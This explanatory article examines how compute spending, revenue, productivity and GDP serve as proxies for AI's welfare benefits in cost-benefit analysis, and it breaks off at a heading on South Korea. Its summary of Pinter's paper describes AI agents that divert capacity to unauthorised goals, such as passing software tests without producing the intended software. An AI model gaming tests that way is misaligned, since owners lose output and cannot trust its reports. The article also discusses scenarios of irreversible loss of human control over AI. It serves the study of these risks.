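# Measuring the Welfare Gains from AI in Cost-Benefit Analysis: Compute, Productivity, Revenue and the Choice of Unit

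## What does a cost-benefit analysis of AI add up?

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a decision by adding up what people would gain and lose from it, usually in money, and comparing the two totals. Governments apply it to roads, medicines and limits on pollution. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

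Arguments about AI safety also rely on cost-benefit analysis, though the calculation often isn't written out. Nearly every safety measure involves a tradeoff. Testing a model before release takes time, restricting what it will do makes it less useful, and chips running safety experiments can't serve customers at the same time. Whether a measure is worthwhile depends partly on how much good the AI would have done without it. The available figures for estimating that good are firms' spending on compute (the computing work that trains and runs AI systems), their revenue, and AI's contribution to productivity or GDP. But the analysis should count welfare, meaning how well off people are, and a figure such as revenue is at best a proxy for it.

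### Two states of the world

A cost-benefit analysis adds up the differences between what happens if a decision goes ahead and what happens if it does not. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, calls the second case "business as usual". Officials must keep it in through the final comparison, even when it fails the proposal's objectives, because the other options are measured against it.

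A cost-benefit analysis of a safety test that would delay an AI service compares the world with the delay to business as usual, in which the company launches on schedule. It counts only the differences between the two. A user who would have been just as happy with a rival's chatbot, for example, loses nothing from the delay. Comparing conditions before and after the delay would give the wrong answer, because demand for the service may grow during the delay even though users go without it for those months.

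*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes this comparison for a whole AI laboratory. In the model, the lab divides a growing stock of compute among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research. In one scenario, the lab runs at full speed. In the other, a policy has it spend the first year on safety research alone, then retrace the full-speed path a year late and put all its leftover compute into more safety research. Gan values the services customers receive each month, gives later months less weight, and compares the totals. Under the policy, customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all of the full-speed service value over two years and 13 percent of it over five.

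The cost of a delay, stated as a percentage, means little unless the period it covers is also given. Gan's figures also assume that quadrupling the compute that serves customers doubles the value of the services, and they aren't based on evidence of what customers would pay.

An analyst must also choose whose welfare to count. The *Green Book* covers a broad range of effects, including health, security and the environment as well as financial returns, but only for residents of the United Kingdom. An AI company may sell worldwide, and an accident with its model may do damage anywhere, so a national analysis would leave out a good part of both the benefits and the harms.

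### Putting a gain into money

Economists cannot measure welfare directly, so they infer it from what people would trade. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least the person would take as compensation for going without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) explains the theory behind both in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*. In the chapter on benefits, the EPA prefers WTP because it reflects how people trade wealth against a benefit and is expressed in money, so costs can be subtracted from it.

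Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) can differ for the same person and the same service, because income limits WTP but not WTA. Someone might pay at most $200 a month for an AI assistant because that is all they can afford, but refuse to give it up for less than $400. The EPA gives the general result that a consumer would pay less to get a lower price than they would accept as compensation for forgoing it.

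The choice between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) depends on what the analyst takes as people's starting point. WTP suits a delayed launch, which withholds something users have never had, while WTA suits the withdrawal of a service that people have built their work around. The two measures are usually close for small sums but can differ widely for large ones, so the choice would hardly matter for a photo-editing tool but might matter a lot for a medical one.

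Before adding gains and losses, an analyst expresses them all in one good, called the numéraire. It is nearly always money, though it could be something else that people want more of, such as years of life. *Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) shows that changing the numéraire can change which of two policies ranks higher.

The welfare a dollar provides also varies. The marginal utility of income is the welfare a person gains from one more dollar, and economists generally assume it falls as people get richer. An extra $100 does more for someone behind on the rent than for someone choosing between holidays. This variation makes it harder to measure welfare in dollars when a price changes a lot, because the change leaves a person effectively richer or poorer and so alters what a dollar is worth to them. It also makes it harder to add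 one person's dollars to another's, because a dollar may be worth different amounts to each.

### Surplus, and what it leaves out

Suppose a user would pay up to $10 for a month of an AI service and the price is $5. The user gains $5, and the sum of such gains over all users is the consumer surplus, which is the area under the demand curve and above the price. The EPA points out that a change in this area exactly measures the change in a consumer's welfare only if the marginal utility of income stays constant, an assumption it calls "almost never true in reality", though the error is probably tiny for a $5 subscription. Willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA), properly measured, do not need that assumption for a single person.

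Producer surplus is the seller's side of the same trade, what sellers receive minus the cost of supplying the service. Adding the two makes the price vanish:

(WTP − price) + (price − cost of supply) = WTP − cost of supply

Every dollar a user pays is a loss to the user and an equal gain to the seller, so the price affects how they split the surplus but not the total, as long as the same people use the service. This is the basic reason revenue is a poor measure of benefit. A company that gives its model away earns nothing from it but may still create a large surplus. If it starts charging and no user leaves, its revenue rises and the total surplus doesn't change.

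A cost-benefit analysis also has to count externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to a transaction and which the price leaves out. The EPA's standard case is a factory whose smoke harms the households downwind. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for that harm, so the factory produces more than it would if they did. Similarly, when an AI service writes convincing messages for a fraudster, the provider and the fraudster are both content with the deal, but it harms a victim who had no part in it. Externalities can also be good, as when a researcher finds a new material with the help of AI and other firms copy it for free. An analyst has to estimate these effects separately, then add the benefits to the surplus and subtract the harms.

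Almost any decision leaves some people better off and others worse off. The usual rule for judging one is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and J. R. Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and, in the EPA's fuller version, if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give the change up. In practice, analysts add up everyone's gains and losses in money and check whether the total is positive. Nobody has to pay any compensation. Hammitt stresses that the payments are hypothetical, and that they are assumed to cost nothing to administer and to leave everyone's behaviour, such as how much they work, unchanged. A positive total therefore shows only that the gains could be shared so that everybody would be better off, and some people may still lose from the change.

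### Two things called "safety costs"

Writers on AI use phrases like "safety costs" for two things that sit on opposite sides of the ledger.

One item in a cost-benefit analysis of AI is the burden of making systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define a "safety tax" as the cost, not necessarily in money, that making a system safe may involve, and they think it is mainly lost performance. Their extreme case is a rule that nobody builds anything more capable than the AI of 2010. This would prevent catastrophes, but it would give up so much that many developers would ignore it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in a passage headed "The Cost of Safety", also describes a burden in computing and time that slows development.

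Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses nearly the same words for the harm. Tsoy's "safety-related costs" are what a firm loses when its model misbehaves. The example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and whose reputation suffers for it. What the firm spends to prevent such accidents goes under another name, "safety investments". In the model a firm's cost per unit of output is

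a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of data that went into safety training, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and β sets how fast extra data shrink that penalty. More safety training makes the second term smaller and the bill for training larger. A headline that a firm's safety costs had doubled could thus mean that it was having more accidents or that it was working harder to avoid them.

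The *cost of a safety measure* is separate from the *expected harm* it is meant to reduce. The cost is the resources the measure uses plus the benefits people forgo because AI is delayed, restricted or less useful. Expected harm is the probability of a harm from AI multiplied by its size. Tsoy's accident losses are only part of expected harm. They cover the travel agency's losses from a bad answer, and include the customer's loss only to the extent that the agency bears it through a fine or a damaged reputation. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes.

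Gan reports lost services and the probability of catastrophe without converting one into the other. The policy that gives up 13 percent of five-year services leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, even if safety research is only as productive as the policy needs it to be. At full speed the probability is 75 percent, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and so a judgement rather than a measurement. Gan does not weight services by the chance that the world survives to enjoy them, so the full-speed lab gets credit for five years of services even though, on these numbers, a catastrophe will probably happen. If a catastrophe would end the services, 13 percent overstates what customers can expect to give up.

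In an analysis of AI, the gains to users are benefits and the expected harm is a cost, but these are reversed in an analysis of a regulation that restricts AI. The EPA counts a regulation's favourable effects as benefits and the opportunities people forgo under it as costs, so by its convention the gains that AI users lose are a cost and the harm avoided is a benefit. Both approaches lead to the same conclusion if each item is counted once. But an analyst who copied figures from both kinds of study could easily subtract the same lost AI services twice, first as a cost of the rule and then as a reduction in its benefits.

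### One service and a three-month delay

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. An AI service has one million users. Of these, 900,000 would pay up to $10 a month for it, and the other 100,000, who perhaps run small businesses with it, would pay up to $200. Everyone pays $5 a month, and the compute to serve each user costs $3 a month.

The company spends $3 million a month on compute and takes in $5 million, so its producer surplus is $2 million. The 900,000 light users gain $5 each, or $4.5 million together, and the 100,000 heavy users gain $195 each, or $19.5 million. Consumer surplus is therefore $24 million and total surplus is $26 million. The shortcut gives the same answer, because users would have paid $29 million in all, and subtracting the $3 million spent on compute leaves $26 million.

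Now a safety test delays the launch by three months. What does the delay cost?

| Measure | One month | Three months | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $3 million | $9 million | Resources that the service would have used |
| Revenue | $5 million | $15 million | Money that users would have paid the company |
| Total surplus | $26 million | $78 million | What the service is worth to users, minus the resources it uses |

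Compute is an input, so it counts as a cost. If the chips can do equally valuable work elsewhere during the delay, the $9 million is a saving, which the $78 million loss already subtracts. If the chips had to stand idle and nothing was saved, the loss would be the full $29 million a month, or $87 million.

Revenue is evidence that somebody valued the service, but most of the revenue forgone during the delay is not a loss to anyone. Users can spend the $15 million they would have paid on other things. Over the three months, the company loses $6 million in producer surplus and users lose $72 million. A company that considered only its profits would count less than a tenth of the combined loss. It would also count little of the harm to outsiders that the test might prevent, so its calculation could favor either too much delay or too little.

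Values also appear to be very unequal among real users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* asks people in the United States whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for various sums. It finds a mean well above the median, a sign that a few users get outsized value. The question measures WTA, and the answers are already net of the price because someone who gives up a service also stops paying for it. In the invented example, the light users would say $5 and the heavy users $195, for a median of $5 and a mean of $24. An analyst who then took off the $5 subscription would be subtracting it twice.

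The choice of measure can settle the decision. Suppose the test is cheap to run and would cut by half a percentage point the probability of an accident that costs outsiders $10 billion. Expected harm then falls by $50 million, which justifies the delay if the delay costs $9 million or $15 million, but not if it costs $78 million. At $78 million, the delay fails the Kaldor-Hicks test because the people at risk could offer at most $50 million for it (if they value the risk at no more than its expected loss), less than the users and the company would lose.

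That verdict depends on the $78 million figure, which rests on two large assumptions. The first is that the service has no externalities beyond the accident that the test addresses. If ordinary use did $26 of harm to outsiders per user per month, through fraud or spam for instance, that harm would cancel the surplus and the delay would cost society nothing. The second is that a dollar counts the same for everyone. The heavy users lose more than four times as much in dollars as the light users, but if a dollar brought a light user five times as much welfare as it brings a heavy user, the light users would lose more welfare.

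An invented example can give users' values as $10 and $200, but in real life analysts can't observe these values directly. They use a proxy such as compute, revenue, productivity or GDP, so they need to know when it moves with welfare and when it does not. Better surveys would help with this, since it is partly a data problem. They would not help much with choosing the unit, because if people trade money against health or time at different rates, the total can depend on which of these the analyst adds up. Surveys also can't determine how much one person's gain should count against another person's loss. When analysts add up dollars, they implicitly weigh these gains and losses in a way that tends to favour richer people.

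## Can spending on compute stand in for the benefits of AI?

Compute spending is the easiest proxy to find, because large technology companies report their capital spending every quarter. But it is a poor measure of welfare, because chips, electricity and data centres are inputs to AI services, and a cost-benefit analysis counts spending on them as a cost.

An analyst who also counts this money as a benefit assumes that AI's output is worth exactly what went into it. Benefits then equal costs by construction, so the analysis can't show whether an AI service is worth more or less than it costs. The invented service with a million users, for example, used $3 million of compute a month and created a surplus of $26 million. If cheaper chips let it serve the same users with $2 million of compute, spending would fall by a third while the surplus rose to $27 million.

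Compute spending might still be a useful index of AI's benefits if the two rose and fell together. Whether they do depends on the steps between buying compute and users benefiting from it.

### Dollars, operations and capability

People use "compute" for the dollars spent on chips, for the operations that the chips perform and, more loosely, for what the resulting AI can do. Prices and algorithms connect these quantities:

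operations = dollars spent ÷ price per operation

tasks done = operations ÷ operations needed per task

Spending on compute can stay constant while the number of tasks it pays for quadruples, if the price per operation halves and better algorithms halve the operations needed per task.

Compute prices change a great deal. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the US Federal Reserve, show that the cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing power has fallen steeply in recent years. But prices can also rise when demand outruns supply. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at a 13.1 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026, after a period of decline. At such times, part of any increase in spending covers higher prices and buys no extra operations.

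Capability does not follow operations in a fixed ratio either. AI companies use much of their compute for experiments, and these need people (or AI systems) with ideas worth testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the compute alone would speed up progress by about 37 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point would hold with other values as long as research needs both inputs.

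Reported capital spending is an imprecise measure of spending on AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, since the company also builds warehouses. But technology companies increasingly lease data centres, so their reported capital spending could understate what they put into AI.

### What investors' spending reveals

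The best argument for the proxy is that companies presumably expect to earn back what they invest. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), an accounting study by economists at the Bank of Italy, puts the capital spending of large technology companies at $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all announced that they would spend more in 2026 than in 2025. Customers pay only for services that they value at the price or more, so they should also gain some consumer surplus. On this reasoning, compute spending is a lower bound on the benefits that investors expect.

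Some evidence suggests that the expectation is reasonable. Carpinelli and colleagues work through the finances of a rack of 72 advanced AI chips, which costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building and power supply. Cloud companies quote rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for an equivalent rack, and running it costs around $0.2 million. At those prices, a rack that is always in use pays for itself within a year. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that the yearly revenue from new data centres could be about as large as the investment in them.

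However, the tenant of such a rack is often an AI company that is itself funded by investors. Its rent is then just more compute spending, and an analyst can learn little from it about how much anyone benefits from the AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one leading lab's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Most of that lab's compute spending was therefore a bet on future services, and an analyst cannot use the rent it paid as evidence that the bet was good.

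### An economy in which output follows compute

Compute would be a much better guide in the economy that Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes. People or computers can do each kind of work there, and the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Better algorithms lower α and more chips raise Q, so the model keeps algorithmic progress separate from the quantity of compute.

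Once AI can do all valuable work, an hour of human labour is worth the compute it saves. Restrepo can therefore convert people's work into units of compute and add it to the machines' compute in a single pool. Production has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output, so output is simply proportional to the pool:

Y = A × (Q + human work in units of compute)

Here Y is output and A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. The formula applies to an economy in which every kind of work is essential to growth. If some work is not essential, the formula has another term for the people who do it, but that term stays bounded while compute keeps growing.

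As the stock of chips grows and the population does not, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. The price of using a unit of compute settles at A, so total payments for compute (A × Q) approach the whole of GDP. An analyst in that economy could closely approximate output by what firms pay to use compute, but not by what they spend on new chips.

This result needs strong assumptions:

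- AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. That includes physical work and work such as therapy, where people may want a human.
- The amount of compute needed for each kind of work has stopped changing.
- Compute grows without limit.
- Production has constant returns to scale.
- Markets are competitive and use compute and labour where they produce the most.

If AI also does scientific research, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, compute growth of 10 percent a year would give output growth of 15 percent.

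The present economy is far from that limit. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and at least 10¹⁵ for one human brain. Several billion brains would then have more than a thousand times the computing power of all those computers. During the transition, if compute constrains automation, each extra unit of compute adds less output than the one before, so doubling compute less than doubles output.

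Even in the limit, compute would measure output, not welfare. Nearly all income would go to the owners of compute, and the model leaves out harm from accidents and misuse.

### When private returns are not social returns

If investors build data centres for demand that never arrives, most of the money is wasted, but a proxy based on spending counts the waste as a benefit. Carpinelli and colleagues see a particular risk in the short life of AI hardware, because new chips may make a data centre obsolete before it has earned back its cost. They think fast payback at current prices makes this less likely, and that owners can often move older chips to lighter work.

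Investors can also be right about their own returns when their spending adds little to the total benefit. Suppose two companies compete for a market that will bring the winner $10 billion in profit, and each spends $4 billion on compute for an even chance of winning. Each expects a net gain of $1 billion, so the spending makes sense for both. But if either company alone would have served customers just as well and at the same price, $4 billion of the combined $8 billion was unnecessary. A race isn't always wasteful, since it may produce a better model or push prices down. But total spending could be the same whether the race helps users or only decides who gets the profit.

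The third problem is that investment in AI can harm people who have no part in it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) models one version of this. Firms install AI capacity and hand it to an AI agent, which splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing software tests without producing the intended software. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, an event that destroys part of everybody's output becomes more likely.

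Market prices partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. When the agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents care about profit, they divert less.

Each owner adds capacity until the last unit costs as much as the dividends it will bring. Pinter then works out what would happen to human welfare if all owners added a little more together. The owner's private gain and cost cancel at that point, which leaves three differences between private and social returns, or "wedges":

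change in welfare = price wedge + incentive wedge + direct-risk wedge

The price wedge arises because one owner's expansion has no noticeable effect on wages, but expansion by all owners raises them. Higher wages make useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner accounted for. The higher wages are not themselves a loss, because workers receive what owners pay. The incentive wedge arises because diversion makes the common loss more likely. Firms can then expect to keep less of their profit, so agents have less reason to do useful work, and output falls. The direct-risk wedge is the increased chance of the loss itself.

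All three wedges are negative when there is one sector and the feedback from risk is not too strong. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 in units of welfare and benefits society by 0.141, about 70 percent of its cost. Welfare would be highest with 14 percent less capacity than the market installs. The owners in the model predict their agents' behaviour correctly, so better forecasts would not close the gap.

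The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose device makers install more AI and produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws the AI agents at software firms away from unauthorised tasks and back to useful work. In Pinter's example, a small expansion in one sector raises welfare and a small expansion in the other lowers it. Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their unauthorised tasks, and expanding the first sector raised welfare in 25 of them. An analyst therefore cannot correct the proxy by taking a fixed percentage off compute spending, because the direction of the error may vary by industry.

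No one knows how large the wedges are in reality. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values in the one-sector case. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion, and the common risk added little to it, but this is weak evidence. The wedges would disappear if owners could prevent diversion altogether.

### How the build-out enters GDP

AI investment also appears in the news as a contribution to GDP growth, which can easily pass for a measure of benefit. Carpinelli and colleagues quote a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to US growth in 2025. Much of the equipment, however, comes from abroad, and this matters because of how statisticians calculate GDP:

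GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys a foreign server for $1 million, investment and imports each rise by $1 million, and GDP stays the same. The investment figure includes goods made anywhere, but GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. The subtraction does not mean that buying the server reduced American production.

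The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues approximate its contribution to growth. They add up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. The method is rough because it includes, for example, power facilities that serve many customers besides data centres, and office computers that have no particular connection to AI.

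Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives the quarterly results. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI build-out contributed about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 percent. Its contribution would have been 1.18 points without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports. In the last quarter of 2025, imports reduced the contribution by 0.61 points, from 0.75 to 0.14.

| Quarter | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
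|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| Early 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The contribution after imports grew fivefold from one quarter to the next, but AI is unlikely to have become five times as beneficial in three months. Carpinelli and colleagues found a similar effect in the first quarter of 2025, when subtracting imports cut the contribution of technology investment from more than 1 point to almost 0.3. For the third quarter of 2026, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) puts the contributions of AI-related investment and imports at about the same size, so they nearly cancel.

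A cost-benefit analysis should not count either figure as a benefit. A buyer has to pay for a foreign server just as for a domestic one, so the whole price is a cost to the country, even though buying the foreign server leaves GDP unchanged. The benefit comes later, when people use the services that the server helps to provide. GDP counts some of those services directly, such as a chatbot subscription that a consumer buys. Others are inputs to products such as cars from a factory that uses AI, and GDP includes them only as part of the product's value. Separately, real GDP misses some of what new services are worth to people.

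These contributions also leave out what the economy would have built with the same resources. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that US residential investment fell at a 3.3 percent rate in the third quarter of 2026 as data centres crowded out home building. Baker describes businesses that cannot find construction workers, partly because of deportations, and notes that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. If builders would otherwise have built houses, the value of those houses is part of the data centres' cost.

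### Safety budgets as a share of compute

Compute is also used to measure effort on safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the company never kept the promise. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives a newer figure for the company. Anthropic has proposed measurements that would let the public see how a lab divides its compute. It estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its own research and development compute during one week (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

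These percentages are not comparable, because they are shares of different things. If a lab uses 70 percent of its compute for research and development, 6 percent of that is 4.2 percent of the lab's total. A 20 percent overhead means 20 extra units for every 100 units of ordinary work, or a sixth of the combined amount. A fifth of one lab's compute may also be a small share of the industry's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a fifth of OpenAI's compute would be 2 to 3 percent of the world's.

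If we know a lab's total compute, we can use the share spent on safety to work out how many chips are working on safety and so are unavailable for anything else. That amount can change quickly even when the share does not. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so the amount for safety also doubles while its share stays at 5 percent. The share also depends on what the lab calls safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to distinguish safety from capabilities work for regulators, but accept that the distinction is too fuzzy to show whether a given activity will end up making AI more capable.

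A share of compute doesn't measure how much risk safety research removes, which depends on how productive the research is, when the lab does it, and how high the risk was to begin with. Gan considers a policy that takes compute from customers and puts most of the safety effort early. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent if it would be 75 percent at full speed, and to 14 percent if it would be 25 percent. Both results depend on an assumed relation between compute and safety knowledge that nobody has measured.

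The share of compute that goes to safety also doesn't measure what people give up. If the value of services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, as Gan assumes, a lab that cuts customers from 45 to 40 percent of its compute reduces that value by about 6 percent. A cut from 10 to 5 percent reduces it by 29 percent, although safety gains the same five points in both cases. If the lab takes the compute from capability research instead, customers keep their current services but wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when the research is finished. In Gan's model, this delay causes a large loss if customers could use those chips and a fairly small one if they could not.

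Slower capability research could leave customers better served for a while. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a lab's capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute and customers get 51 percent. Customers could have had at most 34 percent before, so their share rises by at least 17 points.

Pinter finds that the effect of safety spending on welfare also depends on where the money comes from. When firms pay for more checks on their AI agents and keep the same AI capacity, human welfare may not rise, because useful production expands, wages go up and the agents lose some of their incentive to do useful work. In the one-sector model, a small shift of spending from AI capacity to checks does raise welfare.

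## Does higher productivity mean that people are better off?

Productivity is output per unit of input, so it avoids the main fault of measuring gains by compute spending, which is counting a cost as a benefit. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, including machines and buildings. If AI lets a firm provide the same services with fewer hours of work, the saved hours are a real gain to someone. But productivity statistics may not capture that gain, and they can also rise when nobody is better off.

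### From a faster task to a better-off person

Suppose an accountant prepares 20 tax returns in a 40-hour week, at two hours each. With an AI assistant, each return takes 1.6 hours, so the same 20 returns leave eight hours free. Measured productivity depends on what happens to those eight hours.

| Use of the eight hours | Output per hour at work | Who gains at first |
|---|---|---|
| Five more returns | +25% | The employer, or customers if the fee falls |
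| The same 20 returns at an easier pace | No change | The accountant |
| A shorter week on full pay | +25% | The accountant |
| A shorter week with a fifth less pay | +25% | The employer, and perhaps the accountant |
| More careful checking | No change, unless statisticians adjust for quality | Customers |

The assistant saves the same amount of time in every row, but productivity rises by a quarter in three rows and doesn't change in the other two. The two kinds of shorter week look the same in the statistics, although the accountant clearly gains from one and may lose from the other.

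If the accountant prepares more returns, who benefits depends on the market. Where firms compete hard, the fee falls and customers get most of the gain. A firm with few rivals can keep its fee unchanged and pass the gain to its owners, and wages may rise if accountants are scarce. A cost-benefit analysis in unweighted dollars counts a dollar of gain equally whether it goes to customers, owners or workers, and its total doesn't show who loses a job.

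Higher productivity makes people better off only if the extra output is worth having. Two companies in a lawsuit might each pay their lawyers for twice as many AI-assisted filings. The lawyers produce and sell more per hour, but neither company has a better chance of winning than before.

### Adding up the savings

Most estimates for a whole economy use a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It applies to small improvements in an economy with competitive markets. If an activity makes up 10 percent of the economy and its costs fall by 5 percent, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.5 percent fewer resources. For AI, the formula is:

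gain in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) applied it to the next ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs. AI could help with tasks that make up 20 percent of GDP, and using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those, so it affects 4.6 percent of the economy. It saves 27 percent of labour costs on these tasks, and labour is 53.5 percent of their total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent.

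0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

The gain is therefore about 0.66 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the estimate in the April 2024 draft was 0.71 percent, or about 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

These assumptions date from 2024, and other economists have since put very different numbers into much the same formula. The Stone Center compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) and with three scenarios that Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, published in 2026.

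| Estimate | Tasks AI could affect | Share where it is used | Cost saving | Labour share | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
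| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

A log decline of 0.30 means that cost falls by about 26 percent, and a log decline of 0.80 means that it falls by about 55 percent. Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's, though no single input differs by more than a factor of three, because each result is the product of four uncertain inputs and the differences compound.

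*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a still larger figure, about 20 percent over ten years, by multiplying 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. The calculation leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent profitability share, so it assumes that firms use AI wherever they can. It also uses a productivity increase where the formula requires a cost saving. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour needs about 64 percent less time for each task, and no saving can exceed 100 percent. Using 64 percent would reduce the result to about 7 percent, and including the profitability share as well would reduce it to 1.7 percent.

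*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) probably has the largest data set behind any of these estimates. Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate, from 100,000 conversations, that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average and that AI made them about 80 percent faster. Extrapolated to the economy, this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. TIME gives the equivalent for TFP as 1.1 percent a year, roughly 17 times Acemoglu's rate.

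The 80 percent figure comes from Claude's own judgement of its usefulness, and Anthropic acknowledges that the figure leaves out time people spend on the task outside the chat, such as checking the answer. A vendor's blog post, Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, reports that Anthropic later lowered the 1.8 points to about 1.0 after allowing for unreliable answers. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI gets no better than it was in 2025, and AI has already improved a great deal.

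*The Tragedy of Productivity* reports that in an October 2026 interview, Acemoglu accepted that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected but held that firms were still slow to use them. His July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers?*, which the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (2026) published in translation, still predicts that AI will fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He also points out that the gains from AI had not yet appeared in productivity statistics.

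Even with perfect inputs, the formula would measure only the savings on what the economy already produces. It leaves out new products and faster science. It also treats an hour saved as a cost saved, even if the employer still pays for that hour.

### Output that makes people worse off

Acemoglu also considers "bad tasks", new activities that earn money but harm people, such as using AI to manipulate consumers. GDP includes the revenue even if people pay for a harmful product because they were manipulated, or join an app only because all their friends have.

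Acemoglu's numbers come from research on the harms of social media. As *Contra Acemoglu on AI* summarises them, revenue from manipulative tasks might raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. Each dollar of this output would make people about 36 cents worse off. If the 0.66 percent output gain from ordinary cost savings raised welfare by the same amount, the two effects together would raise output by about 2.7 percent and leave people very slightly worse off than without AI.

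Acemoglu doesn't include new tasks, good or bad, in his final estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he gives no reason to expect AI to do the same kind of harm as social media, and that he puts a number on bad new tasks while ignoring good ones. This is a fair criticism of the 0.72 percent as a forecast, because AI might create far more useful new work than harmful work.

However, the argument against using output as a proxy for welfare holds even if only a minority of new tasks are bad. Suppose each dollar of revenue from new tasks made people 36 cents better off if the task was good and 36 cents worse off if it was bad. GDP would rise by 2 percent whatever the mix, but welfare would not change if half the new revenue came from bad tasks, and it would fall if more than half did.

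### Time saved at work in South Korea

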